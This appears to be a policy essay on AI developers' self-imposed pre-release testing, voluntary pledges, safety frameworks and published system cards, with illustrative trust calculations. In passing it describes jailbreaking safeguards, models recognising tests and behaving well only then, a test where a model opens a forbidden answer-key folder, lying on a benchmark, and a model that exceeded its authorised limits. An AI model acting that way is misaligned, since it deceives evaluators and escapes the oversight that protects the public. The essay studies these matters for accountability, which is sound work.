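# Pre-release AI testing that developers impose on themselves before the law does, and whether publishing the results builds trust

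## What is tested before release, who sees the results, and what trust means

Pre-release evaluation means testing an AI model before its developer offers it to the public. The tests cover what the model can do, how well its safeguards work, and how it behaves. Frontier developers, the companies whose models are among the most capable of the day, test their own models this way and publish some of the results, usually in a system card, a report released with the model.

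In June 2026 two of these companies asked the US government to require testing by law. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, set out its proposal in the *Advanced AI Framework*. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published a blueprint for a federal law. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's commentary *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the OpenAI blueprint's most important requirements are evaluations for severe risks, comparable transparency reports, third-party audits and a condition on government purchasing.

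AI developers can have their models tested before release without waiting for Congress to require it. According to Anthropic's *Policy* page, the company already submits its models before deployment to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, which test models for their governments. Self-application means following a rule you propose for everyone before the law requires you to. Should a developer do this, and if it publishes the results, do people have a reason to trust the developer?

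What a developer tests before release matters beyond the company itself, because voluntary practice tends to become law. The think tank CSIS compared US state bills in *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) and found that the most demanding ones had stalled, while modest ones that matched existing industry practice had passed. If that pattern holds, developers' own testing will help shape what the law covers, and weak testing could lead to weak legal requirements.

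### Three kinds of test

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. For example, the UK AI Security Institute found in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that the best models were up to 90% better than human experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. This ability could help biologists with their research, but it could also help someone develop a biological weapon. The result doesn't show whether a model would give that help to someone with bad intentions.

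A safeguard evaluation addresses that gap. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* defines misuse safeguards as technical measures that stop users from getting harmful information or actions out of a model. To test them, a tester asks the model for help with something forbidden and, when it refuses, tries to "jailbreak" it by finding wording or a trick that gets past the refusal. The institute found that the models with the strongest safeguards now require longer and more sophisticated attacks to break, though only for certain kinds of malicious request.

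An alignment evaluation tests whether a model acts as its developer intends, including when it believes that nobody is watching. For example, testers might give a model a hard programming task and leave the answer key in a folder that it does not have permission to open, with no sign that it is being monitored. The model fails if it opens the folder. However, a model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave well only for that reason. This makes a pass on an alignment test harder to interpret than a pass on most other tests.

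People did not always separate tests of a model's capabilities from tests of its safeguards. The UK's AI Safety Institute, as it was called until February 2025, at first defined evaluation as assessing a model's capabilities. It said its red-teaming, in which experts spend time probing a model, covered both what the model could do and whether its safeguards would break. The distinction matters when a company announces that a model "passed", because a model can have dangerous capabilities and still be reasonable to release behind strong safeguards. Anthropic notes in its framework that such a model stops being safe if someone steals it and removes the safeguards.

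### Four choices inside every testing rule

"Mandatory testing" can describe very different arrangements. Any testing rule has to settle who sets the test, who runs it, who sees the result, and what happens if the result is bad. Anthropic's proposed law is a useful example because it covers all four.

The law would name four risks to test for: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The developer would choose the evaluations and describe them in its safety framework, its published policy on how it tests for risks and decides what to do about them.

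The developer again does most of the testing. But Anthropic concedes that "self-assessment is not enough", and within six months of the law's enactment each developer would have to engage at least one independent evaluator, an outside body with no financial interest in it. The evaluator would get access to the developer's most capable models and unredacted reports, and would state in a published review whether it agreed with the developer's view of the risk.

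The evaluator would see more than the public. Developers could remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger public safety or national security, as long as they noted what kind of information they had removed. Anthropic adds a condition for the risk report, a public assessment due every six months. Someone who reads only the public version should reach a similar overall conclusion about the risk as someone who has all the information. Reports of serious incidents would go to a government agency within 15 days and would be exempt from public records laws.

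Anthropic lists several ways the agency might respond to a bad result. It could fine the developer, bar it from deploying further models until it corrected the violation, or in extreme cases restrict models already in use. An optional limit would stop the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk, so it could penalise a company for deploying a dangerous model only if the company's own risk assessment or the outside evaluation had found the danger. Under that option, a lenient evaluator would also weaken the penalties.

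Deciding whether to release a model based on a test result is hard even when everyone acts in good faith. If a tester reports that a safeguard held for ten hours against a skilled attacker, someone still has to judge whether ten hours is enough. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* addresses this problem with an example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a given setting.

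A rule can make one of these choices voluntary and another compulsory. A US executive order of June 2026 directed federal agencies to develop a classified process for benchmarking frontier models. The order was formally voluntary (Tech Policy Press, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The government sets the test, but developers can decline to take it and outsiders cannot inspect it. By contrast, a company with a duty to publish a safety framework must publish it and follow it, but chooses much of what it contains.

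A developer can set its own tests, run them, publish the results and promise to hold back a model that does badly. But it cannot fine itself, and it can withdraw the promise. Even outsiders invited to test a model work largely on the company's terms. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers usually grant access through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Several of these authors work for organisations that test models from outside, so they have some stake in the conclusion, but the point about contracts does not depend on that.

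### Trust and trustworthiness

Anthropic claims that informing the public about the risks of a company's models "improves public trust". If it does, the value of that added trust depends on whether the company deserves it.

The standard account in management research separates the two ideas. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control them. Trust therefore belongs to the person who takes the risk. Trustworthiness belongs to the party on the other side, and the authors divide it into three factors:

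- **Ability** is skill in the relevant domain. For a developer this would include finding a dangerous capability before release and building a safeguard that holds.
- **Benevolence** is wanting to do good to the person who trusts you, apart from any profit in it.
- **Integrity** is keeping to principles that the other person finds acceptable. Matching actions to words is part of it.

Test results are mainly evidence of ability. A company that already follows the rule it recommends gives some evidence of integrity, since its conduct at least matches its advice. Neither is strong evidence of benevolence, because a company might do both to win customers or to head off a stricter law. However, Mayer and colleagues were modelling how one individual comes to trust another inside an organisation, and their factors describe how trustworthy someone *seems*. The model is therefore best used as a checklist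 when applied to the public's trust in a company.

It also gives a reason to doubt that legislation will produce trust. People can cooperate without trusting each other if some outside control will punish deceit. A law that heavily penalized false safety reports might let readers rely on those reports without trusting the companies that write them any more than before, though it could still be a good law.

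In her 2013 talk *What we don't understand about trust*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill called more trust a stupid aim, pointing out that the people who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff had too much of it. She argued that we should aim to trust the trustworthy and refuse the rest, which means judging whether someone is competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand. Her list leaves out benevolence, which makes it easier to apply to a company, because people can find out whether a developer's reports are accurate without knowing whether it cares about them.

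O'Neill also suggests what good evidence looks like. She trusts the shop that sells her socks because it takes them back without questions, and so has made itself vulnerable to her. By that reasoning, a developer gives better evidence by letting an evaluator publish criticism the developer cannot veto than by publishing a long report it edited itself. A promise that the company can drop as soon as it becomes expensive does not make the company vulnerable in this way.

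O'Neill doubts that more openness would help on its own. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002), she argues that deception damages trust but secrecy often does not. Publication can even make deception worse, because people who know that their words will be public may massage them. Readers need specific claims that they can trace to a source and check. This argument doesn't depend on the polling that O'Neill has sometimes used to support it, which is shaky evidence. In a 2009 lecture, *What makes a Good Auditor?*, she said that polls had generally shown trust falling as accountability grew stricter, but in 2002 and again in 2013 she doubted that there was good evidence of any fall.

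Brundage and colleagues, who write from within the AI field, reach a similar conclusion. They argue that transparency alone cannot produce well-calibrated trust in frontier developers, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and most readers could not interpret them anyway. They propose that auditors examine the private material and publish their conclusions. O'Neill would add that an audit is worth having only if it shows who is trustworthy and who is not, and that an audit that encourages trust in the untrustworthy is worse than no audit.

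Publishing test results, whether voluntarily or because the law requires it, succeeds if people come to rely more on the developers and models that deserve trust and less on those that don't. A rise in trust alone doesn't show that publication worked. Publication has also worked if trust falls because a report exposed a real problem.

### How far a good result should move a reader

The following numbers illustrate the standard, but nobody has measured them for a real model. Suppose a reader thinks a new model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, as if it were drawn at random from 100 safe models and 100 unsafe ones. The developer's own test passes 95 of the safe models and 80 of the unsafe ones. An independent test passes the same 95 safe models but only 20 of the unsafe ones.

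| | Self-run test | Independent test |
|---|---|---|
| Safe models that pass | 95 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Unsafe models that pass | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Chance that a model is safe if it passes | 95/175 = 54% | 95/115 = 83% |
| Chance that a model is safe if it fails | 5/25 = 20% | 5/85 = 6% |

A reader who starts out 50% confident that a model is safe should become much more confident if it passes the independent test, but only slightly more confident if it passes the self-run test. Both tests are equally good at recognising safe models, so the difference comes entirely from how often each test passes an unsafe one.

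By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a model is safe after it passes a test equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the pass rate for safe models divided by the pass rate for unsafe ones. The multiplier is 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2, for the self-run test and 0.95/0.20, or 4.75, for the independent test. These multipliers apply whatever the starting odds. A sceptic who gave the model a 20% chance of being safe should raise that to 23% after the self-run pass, or to 54% after the independent one.

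If a developer's own tests went wrong for unrelated reasons, passing about nine separate ones would make up the difference and match one independent pass. But tests by the same team on the same model probably share blind spots. O'Neill's comparison fits such repeated testing: buying extra copies of a newspaper does not make the story any more credible.

A failure on the self-run test lowers the reader's confidence that the model is safe from 50% to 20%, because this lenient test seldom fails a safe model. A company's admission of a problem therefore deserves much more weight than its reassurance. But a company that publishes by choice can withhold a failure, and readers who don't know that the test took place can't infer anything from its silence. An enforced duty to publish every result would prevent this.

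Unlike in the example, readers of real reports do not know the pass rates. Brundage and colleagues observe that public information rarely shows the precise conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld a negative finding. Either omission could hide a pass rate of 80% for unsafe models. Independent testing does not guarantee a rate of 20% either, because the model may still recognise the test, and a company free to choose its evaluator may pick an easy one. Anthropic acknowledges the risk of this "evaluator shopping" and suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best of them to developers at random.

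Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how much confidence an audit justifies. At the lowest, which they consider the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the highest, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels not yet feasible. In the meantime, a developer could provide some direct evidence of how well its own tests work by running them on a model it had deliberately made unsafe and publishing how often that model passed.

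## Voluntary promises since 2023 and how they were kept

In July 2023, frontier developers first promised as a group to test their models and publish the results. They made a second set of promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and a third at the White House in September 2026. None of the three pledges sets a penalty for breaking it, so the record shows how developers behave without one.

### What the companies promised

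The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out eight commitments, two of which concern testing and publication. Companies would use staff and outsiders to red-team their models for biological, chemical and cyber risks, for the models' ability to copy themselves, and for harms to society. They would also publish a report on every significant new model, including the safety evaluations they had run and the results of adversarial tests used to judge whether the model was fit to release. They could leave out details of dangerous capabilities that would be irresponsible to disclose.

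The promise to publish was clear but covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", a frontier then set by models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. Read literally, the promise did not require a company to publish anything about a new model slightly weaker than its rival's best. Seven companies signed at first: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the government changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model when eight more joined in September 2023. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in 2024. The commitments set no deadline for the reports and did not say what a company should do if a model tested badly.

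*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), from AGORA's archive of AI policy documents, asks each company to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. Each company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot keep the risks below its thresholds. Sixteen companies agreed to publish a safety framework covering these points before the next summit, in France in February 2025.

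The Seoul text is weaker on publication. Companies promise to tell the public how they carry out the commitments, unless doing so would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit. They should share more detail with trusted parties such as their home governments. They also reaffirmed that publicly reporting capabilities and limitations is good practice, but the text does not specifically require them to publish safety test results. Companies may change their approach later if they explain the change publicly.

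On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four points, under which each company will:

1. Run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, and that stop the models from hacking other systems.
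2. Give an internal team the power to check that the controls work and to get problems fixed.
3. Work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls are operating as intended.
4. Appoint an independent committee of the board to receive reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors.

None of the four points requires a company to publish a result. The auditor reports to the board, and the public learns of the findings only if the company chooses to release them. The Accord also sets no test that a model must pass before release. The auditor checks whether the controls work as the company intends, so the company decides how strict they are. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that the agreement should give people more confidence in the technology, but it does not guarantee them any new information.

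| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 7, later 16 | 16, later 20 | 6 |
| Testing | Internal and external red-teaming | Risk assessment before deployment, with outside tests "as appropriate" | Internal monitoring, with an outside check of the controls |
| Public test results | Yes, for models in scope | Not specifically | No |
| Holding back a dangerous model | Not mentioned | Yes, in the extreme case | Not mentioned |

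The promise to publish has become weaker with each round. This may be partly because laws such as California's SB 53 had made some publication compulsory by 2026, so companies saw less need to promise it again.

### What the compliance studies found

Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments from 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company reports its safety evaluations, and scored all 16 signatories on what each had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers scored every company separately. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (76%), and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the commitments.

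The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Amazon and Meta each scored 67%, and Apple came last with 13%. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming had covered all the risks named in the commitment.

These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. A company that tested thoroughly but kept quiet about it scored zero, although most of the commitments never asked for public evidence. That may partly explain the very low scores for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, where 11 companies got nothing. (The paper puts the average for this commitment at 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Its scores for individual companies fit the lower figure.)

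Some of the scoring was generous. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even when the company also did things that contradicted it. For indicators about a particular model, they looked only at the company's flagship, so a company could earn full marks for reporting while releasing other models without a report.

It is also unclear how much the promises changed what companies did. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, scored 74% on average, compared with 41% for the other signatories. The first companies to sign also scored higher than those that joined two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were closer to the early signatories' existing practices. If so, the leading developers mostly pledged to do what they already did. Similarly, CSIS found that the state bills that passed were those that matched industry practice.

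The Seoul promise is easier to check because it required companies to publish a document by a set date. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, graded the signatories when the deadline passed. In a press release carried by the Journal of Cyber Policy, *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), the group said that most of them, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fully kept the promise. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, at a time when 20 had signed. That count includes any company that published a policy, whether or not it followed it.

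The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology, grades safety practices more broadly. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. The table gives the results for the five large US developers on a scale from 0 to 4.3, beside their overall scores from the *AI Safety Index* (2025).

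| Company | Overall, summer 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Risk assessment, 2026 | Safety framework, 2026 | Information sharing, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | B- |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | C- | D+ |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 (F) | D- | D | D |

The other four companies (Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral) each received a D- or an F. The three leaders did better on sharing information than on assessing risk, so a reader who judged them by how much they publish would overrate them.

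The grades are expert opinion, and the experts chose their own weights. The institute also has a cause to promote. Its chair, Max Tegmark, said when the index came out that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff", as quoted in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Two of the ten indicators for information sharing reward a company for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence. Small differences in score therefore mean little. These weaknesses are less likely to explain the large gap between the top three companies and xAI, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also took the top three places in Wang and colleagues' study of different promises.

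### Late and missing reports

Three releases in 2025 raised the question of whether developers were keeping their promise to publish. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published its model card, a short version of a system card, about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a model card in August.

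Whether these companies broke their commitments depends on the exact wording. The 2023 commitments set no deadline, so Google could say that its late report met them. But by then people had been using the model for weeks, and outside experts had lost the chance to object before release. OpenAI's defence fits the scope clause, which exempts any model that does not advance the frontier. xAI never signed the 2023 commitments, but in Seoul it had affirmed that it would follow current best practice, including public reporting.

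Hersey (2025) reports in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* that, by September 2025, civil society groups feared Google DeepMind's new way of releasing models failed to meet its commitments. Hersey also saw the companies' voluntary work with government testers as partly an attempt to avoid strict rules.

A similar dispute followed in February 2026, when Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for hard problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's safety framework calls for fresh evaluations after a "material increase in performance". According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, when the Midas Project asked whether Google had published any, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older model,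 whose evaluations still applied. The spokesperson later added that extra tests had confirmed it was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on this new model from the start, which Google had not confirmed. Even if she is wrong, the public had no evidence of the extra tests beyond the spokesperson's statement.

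By the middle of 2026 practice varied widely:

- **Anthropic** publishes a system card with each new model family. Anthropic says that it also publishes a risk report every three to six months, which independent outside parties review.
- **OpenAI** publishes system cards too, and the Future of Life Institute's panel ranked it first for risk assessment because of its broad tests and its work with outside testers. The panel wanted it to test models before its own staff use them widely, instead of afterwards.
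- **Google DeepMind** publishes model cards and has extended its framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and models it uses internally. The panel could not tell who inside the company, apart from its executives, could stop a release.
- **Meta** has published a more detailed framework than before, but the panel still asked it to set up a way of auditing whether it follows it.
- **xAI** has a framework with thresholds, but the panel found no procedure connecting a breach to the decision to release.

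In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

### How a safety framework works

A developer writes its safety framework before it knows how a model will perform. It picks a danger, such as help with building a biological weapon, sets the capability level at which that danger would become serious, and tests each new model against that threshold. If a model crosses the threshold, the developer must add specified safeguards before release. If it cannot make them work, it is supposed to hold the model back.

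xAI's framework of August 2025 contains an unusually simple example. xAI would measure how often a model lied on a benchmark called MASK, and would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI explained that it had designed the model for coding, so the threshold did not apply. Gallagher replies that losing control of a model is arguably a greater risk when the model can take actions, as coding models do. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%. That may have been a coincidence, but a score just under the limit is also what you would expect if a developer kept adjusting a model until it passed.

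Thresholds without numbers are even easier to dispute. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classified as "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. Gallagher says this classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, in which the model acts in ways OpenAI did not intend. OpenAI conceded in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. It argued that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work on their own over long periods. It added that it had no robust way to test for that ability.

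Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz, who both write about AI safety, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous. But OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and released the model, and no outside body could settle the question before the release. Under OpenAI's reading, a safeguard that applies only to models with a certain ability might never apply if nobody can test for that ability reliably. A cautious developer would assume that a model has the ability if it cannot rule that out.

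A company's leaders usually make the final safety decisions. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group, but its leaders can override it, and the Future of Life Institute recommends removing that power. Leaders can also change the company's safety framework. Gallagher contrasts this with financial accounting, where companies must follow rules written by an independent board under a government regulator's supervision. She concludes that outside audits will achieve little if the auditor has to check a company against rules it designed to be easy.

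Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst whom Gallagher cites, makes a serious case for leaving the rules to companies. He argues that the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, so technologists should lead. The disputes above don't refute him, since a legislator might have written a worse threshold than xAI did, but they do show that a company shouldn't be the only judge of whether its own threshold applies. It could write its own rules and let an outsider interpret them.

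### When a company holds back a model, and when it changes the rule

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The decision followed internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026).

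This is the strongest case in favour of self-imposed testing. OpenAI gave up a launch because its own evaluation found a problem with the model's alignment. The written framework doesn't deserve all the credit, though, because OpenAI's leaders could also have allowed the release. Their choice is evidence about their judgement that month, but it would be stronger evidence about the next model if they had been required to make it.

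Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, committed the company to pause if a model reached a dangerous capability before the matching safeguards were ready. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment in February 2026.

Gallagher reports two main reasons given by people at Anthropic. Jared Kaplan, the chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company could not make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, worried about its effect on the tests, because everyone involved is under great pressure to find no dangerous capability if finding one would force a slowdown that ruined the business. Karnofsky does not think this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable calls, but he says it was real.

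He is right that strict promises have a drawback. When a developer runs its own tests, a harsher penalty for failing can make the tests less reliable, so that more unsafe models pass. Dropping the penalty is one fix, but the company could instead give the testing to someone who loses nothing when a model fails. Anthropic has partly done this by having outsiders review its risk reports. Their review protects the accuracy of the findings, but it does not restore the promise to act on them.

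Kaplan's argument depends on what competitors would do. If Anthropic paused and its customers moved to a less careful company, the pause would cost Anthropic a lot and might leave the public no safer. But every leading developer can make the same argument about the others. By July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause even if their competitors did not. The institute's reviewers accused them of changing the standards they had promised to meet.

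In July 2024 two critics, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, predicted that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because the investors and computing suppliers who fund frontier models would not accept limits on their returns. Gallagher agrees that competition was the cause. She thinks Anthropic's policy failed because it applied only to Anthropic, which is close to Kaplan's view. They disagree about how far this excuses the company, since a promise to put safety first is only useful when keeping it is commercially costly.

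It is debatable whether Anthropic broke the promise it made in Seoul. Anthropic committed not to deploy a model with intolerable risks, but the text also allows a company to change its approach if it does so publicly and gives reasons. Anthropic changed its policy openly and explained why, so it can claim to have followed the procedure. However, the same procedure would allow a company to give up almost any safeguard through a series of revisions, as long as it explained each one.

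OpenAI had already made some of its rules depend on what its rivals do. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework allows it to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions would help, but OpenAI alone would judge whether it had met them. The least careful developer can also lower the standard for a more careful one under this clause. Still, stating exceptions in advance misleads people less than making an absolute promise and dropping it later.

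Both companies have since endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development together. The Future of Life Institute points out that such a pause would take effect only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. No company has offered to go first, and the proposals do not define what would start or end a pause, or who would decide. A company that offers to follow a rule once everyone else must follow it is recommending a policy rather than applying the rule to itself, because its own conduct does not have to change in the meantime.

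Anthropic has also kept its most detailed promises where the law can't enforce them. Gallagher notes that the company wrote a separate, thinner document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy SB 53. She thinks the company is treating legislation as an exercise in minimising commitments. Anthropic says its voluntary policy describes what it believes best practice should be, even where this goes beyond legal requirements. These descriptions can both be true, because a company that could be fined for missing its own targets has a reason to set lower ones, and keeping two documents lets it set higher targets in the voluntary one without that risk. However, Anthropic can change the voluntary policy, the more detailed of the two, whenever it likes.

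### Can the Federal Trade Commission enforce a public promise?

Some supporters of voluntary pledges argue that the pledges have legal force. US law forbids companies to deceive consumers, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against those that do. They say the FTC could therefore treat a developer's broken public promise to test its models as deception. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes this point in a largely favourable commentary on the Accord.

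The FTC's *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983) defines a deceptive claim, omission or practice as one that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The following invented cases show what this standard might cover.

| What the developer says | What it does | Is a deception case plausible? |
|---|---|---|
| "We tested this model for biological risks" | It ran no such test | Yes, because the claim is a false statement of fact |
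| "An independent auditor reviews our controls" | It quietly ends the audits but keeps making the claim | Yes, for as long as it repeats the claim |
| "Our internal controls are robust" | The controls turn out to be weak | Only with difficulty, because nobody has defined "robust" |
| "We will pause if a model crosses this threshold" | It announces that it no longer promises this | Probably not, because it has told everyone |

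The argument works best against a lie about something specific. It would not have stopped Anthropic from revising its policy, since Anthropic did so in public. It might not apply to a release like GPT-5.3-Codex either, because OpenAI admitted in its report that its safeguards might appear to fall short. Even in the stronger cases, the FTC would have to show that the claim mattered to customers. That might be easy to show for a bank that chose a model for its safety record, but hard for someone who uses a free chatbot to plan holidays.

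Somebody also has to find out that the company broke its promise. The Accord makes this difficult, because the audit reports go to the board and no one has to publish them. The FTC can demand documents, but it needs a reason to look, and it will miss most breaches that nobody leaks. Leaks do sometimes happen. Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that *The New York Times* used internal emails to report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the July 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

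Duball reports that the government announced no enforcement mechanism with the Accord, which Trump called "morally binding". When Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC. This omission does not limit the FTC's powers, but it suggests that he was not thinking of lawsuits over broken promises. A first deception case also typically ends in an order about future conduct, with fines only if the company later violates the order. That may come too late if the company has already released a dangerous model.

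The Cato Institute also has doubts about the Accord, which does not specify who decides whether controls are robust, or whether a good audit protects a company from legal action. Without clear limits, officials could punish companies they dislike and ignore the rest. A new developer that never signed would have made no promise. But the institute suggests that courts might come to treat the Accord as the industry's standard of care, so a developer that ignored it could lose a negligence case even if it had not signed. That could give the pledge force, but only after someone had suffered harm and a court had ruled.

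Enforcement through deception law also favors companies that promise less. If a developer promises that a named auditor will run a particular test before every release, the FTC can check whether that happened. Promising only to act responsibly carries almost no legal risk, and promising nothing carries none. As long as companies choose their own promises, they have a legal reason to keep those promises vague.

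## Model reports: which test results are published and what they show

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and published two documents about its safety. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers dozens of evaluations, and the *Safety overview* (2026) summarizes them in seven points. Anthropic had published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 two days earlier.

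Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that block some biology and cybersecurity tasks. A test result therefore means little unless the reader knows which version it came from. OpenAI faces the same problem, and for its most sensitive biology tests it also uses a "helpful-only" version of Astra, which answers questions that the public version would refuse.

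The table shows OpenAI's main conclusions about Astra. High and Critical are risk levels in its Preparedness Framework, and GPT-5.6 Sol is Astra's predecessor.

| Risk | OpenAI's conclusion | A central result | Outside testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | High | Above the threshold on three of four laboratory tests | SecureBio |
| Cyberattack | Critical | Working attacks on a browser and an operating system | Irregular, and four red-teaming firms |
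| Loss of control | Better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol | 34 serious flags in 54,218 simulated tasks, down from 73 | Apollo Research, UK AI Security Institute |
| Automated AI research | Below High | Solved 78% of 41 real research bugs | None reported |

Anthropic sometimes reaches its conclusions by comparing a new model with one it has already assessed. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, the company reasons that Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had already judged to pose very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 shows no new concerning alignment properties. This avoids repeating work, but anyone checking the verdict on Opus 5 also has to check the earlier one on Fable 5, and any mistake there carries over.

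### Biological and chemical weapons

OpenAI rates a model High if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI suspects that novices mostly lack practical laboratory skill, so it tests the model with four sets of questions about laboratory work, mostly on experiments that have gone wrong. It then compares the model's scores with human experts' scores.

| Test | Threshold | Astra, refusals counted as wrong | Astra, refusals counted as right |
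|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (322 questions) | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Published laboratory protocols (108) | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Tacit knowledge (60) | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Unpublished laboratory protocols (156) | 36% | 48% | 63% |

Astra refuses many of these questions because OpenAI trained it to, which makes it look less capable than it is. OpenAI therefore also calculates a score that counts every refusal as correct. On that score, Astra passes three of the four thresholds, and OpenAI treats it as High. It would pass only two if refusals counted as wrong.

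The thresholds come from the scores of experts who answered the same questions. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, gave its virology questions to 36 specialists, who averaged 22%. Astra's score of 56% is strong evidence that it can troubleshoot an experiment on paper, but weaker evidence that a novice using it could do the work in a laboratory. OpenAI accepts that studies of people in real laboratories may change its conclusion.

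A model reaches Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering cycle without a person. OpenAI tests for this with harmless stand-ins, such as predicting how mutations change the function of a well-studied human protein. Astra scored 0.40 on that test, below the threshold of 0.60, and also fell short on three others. OpenAI describes all four thresholds as preliminary. It consulted 14 outside experts on three of them and says setting them is difficult. Readers can see that Astra fell short, but have little basis for judging whether OpenAI set the thresholds correctly.

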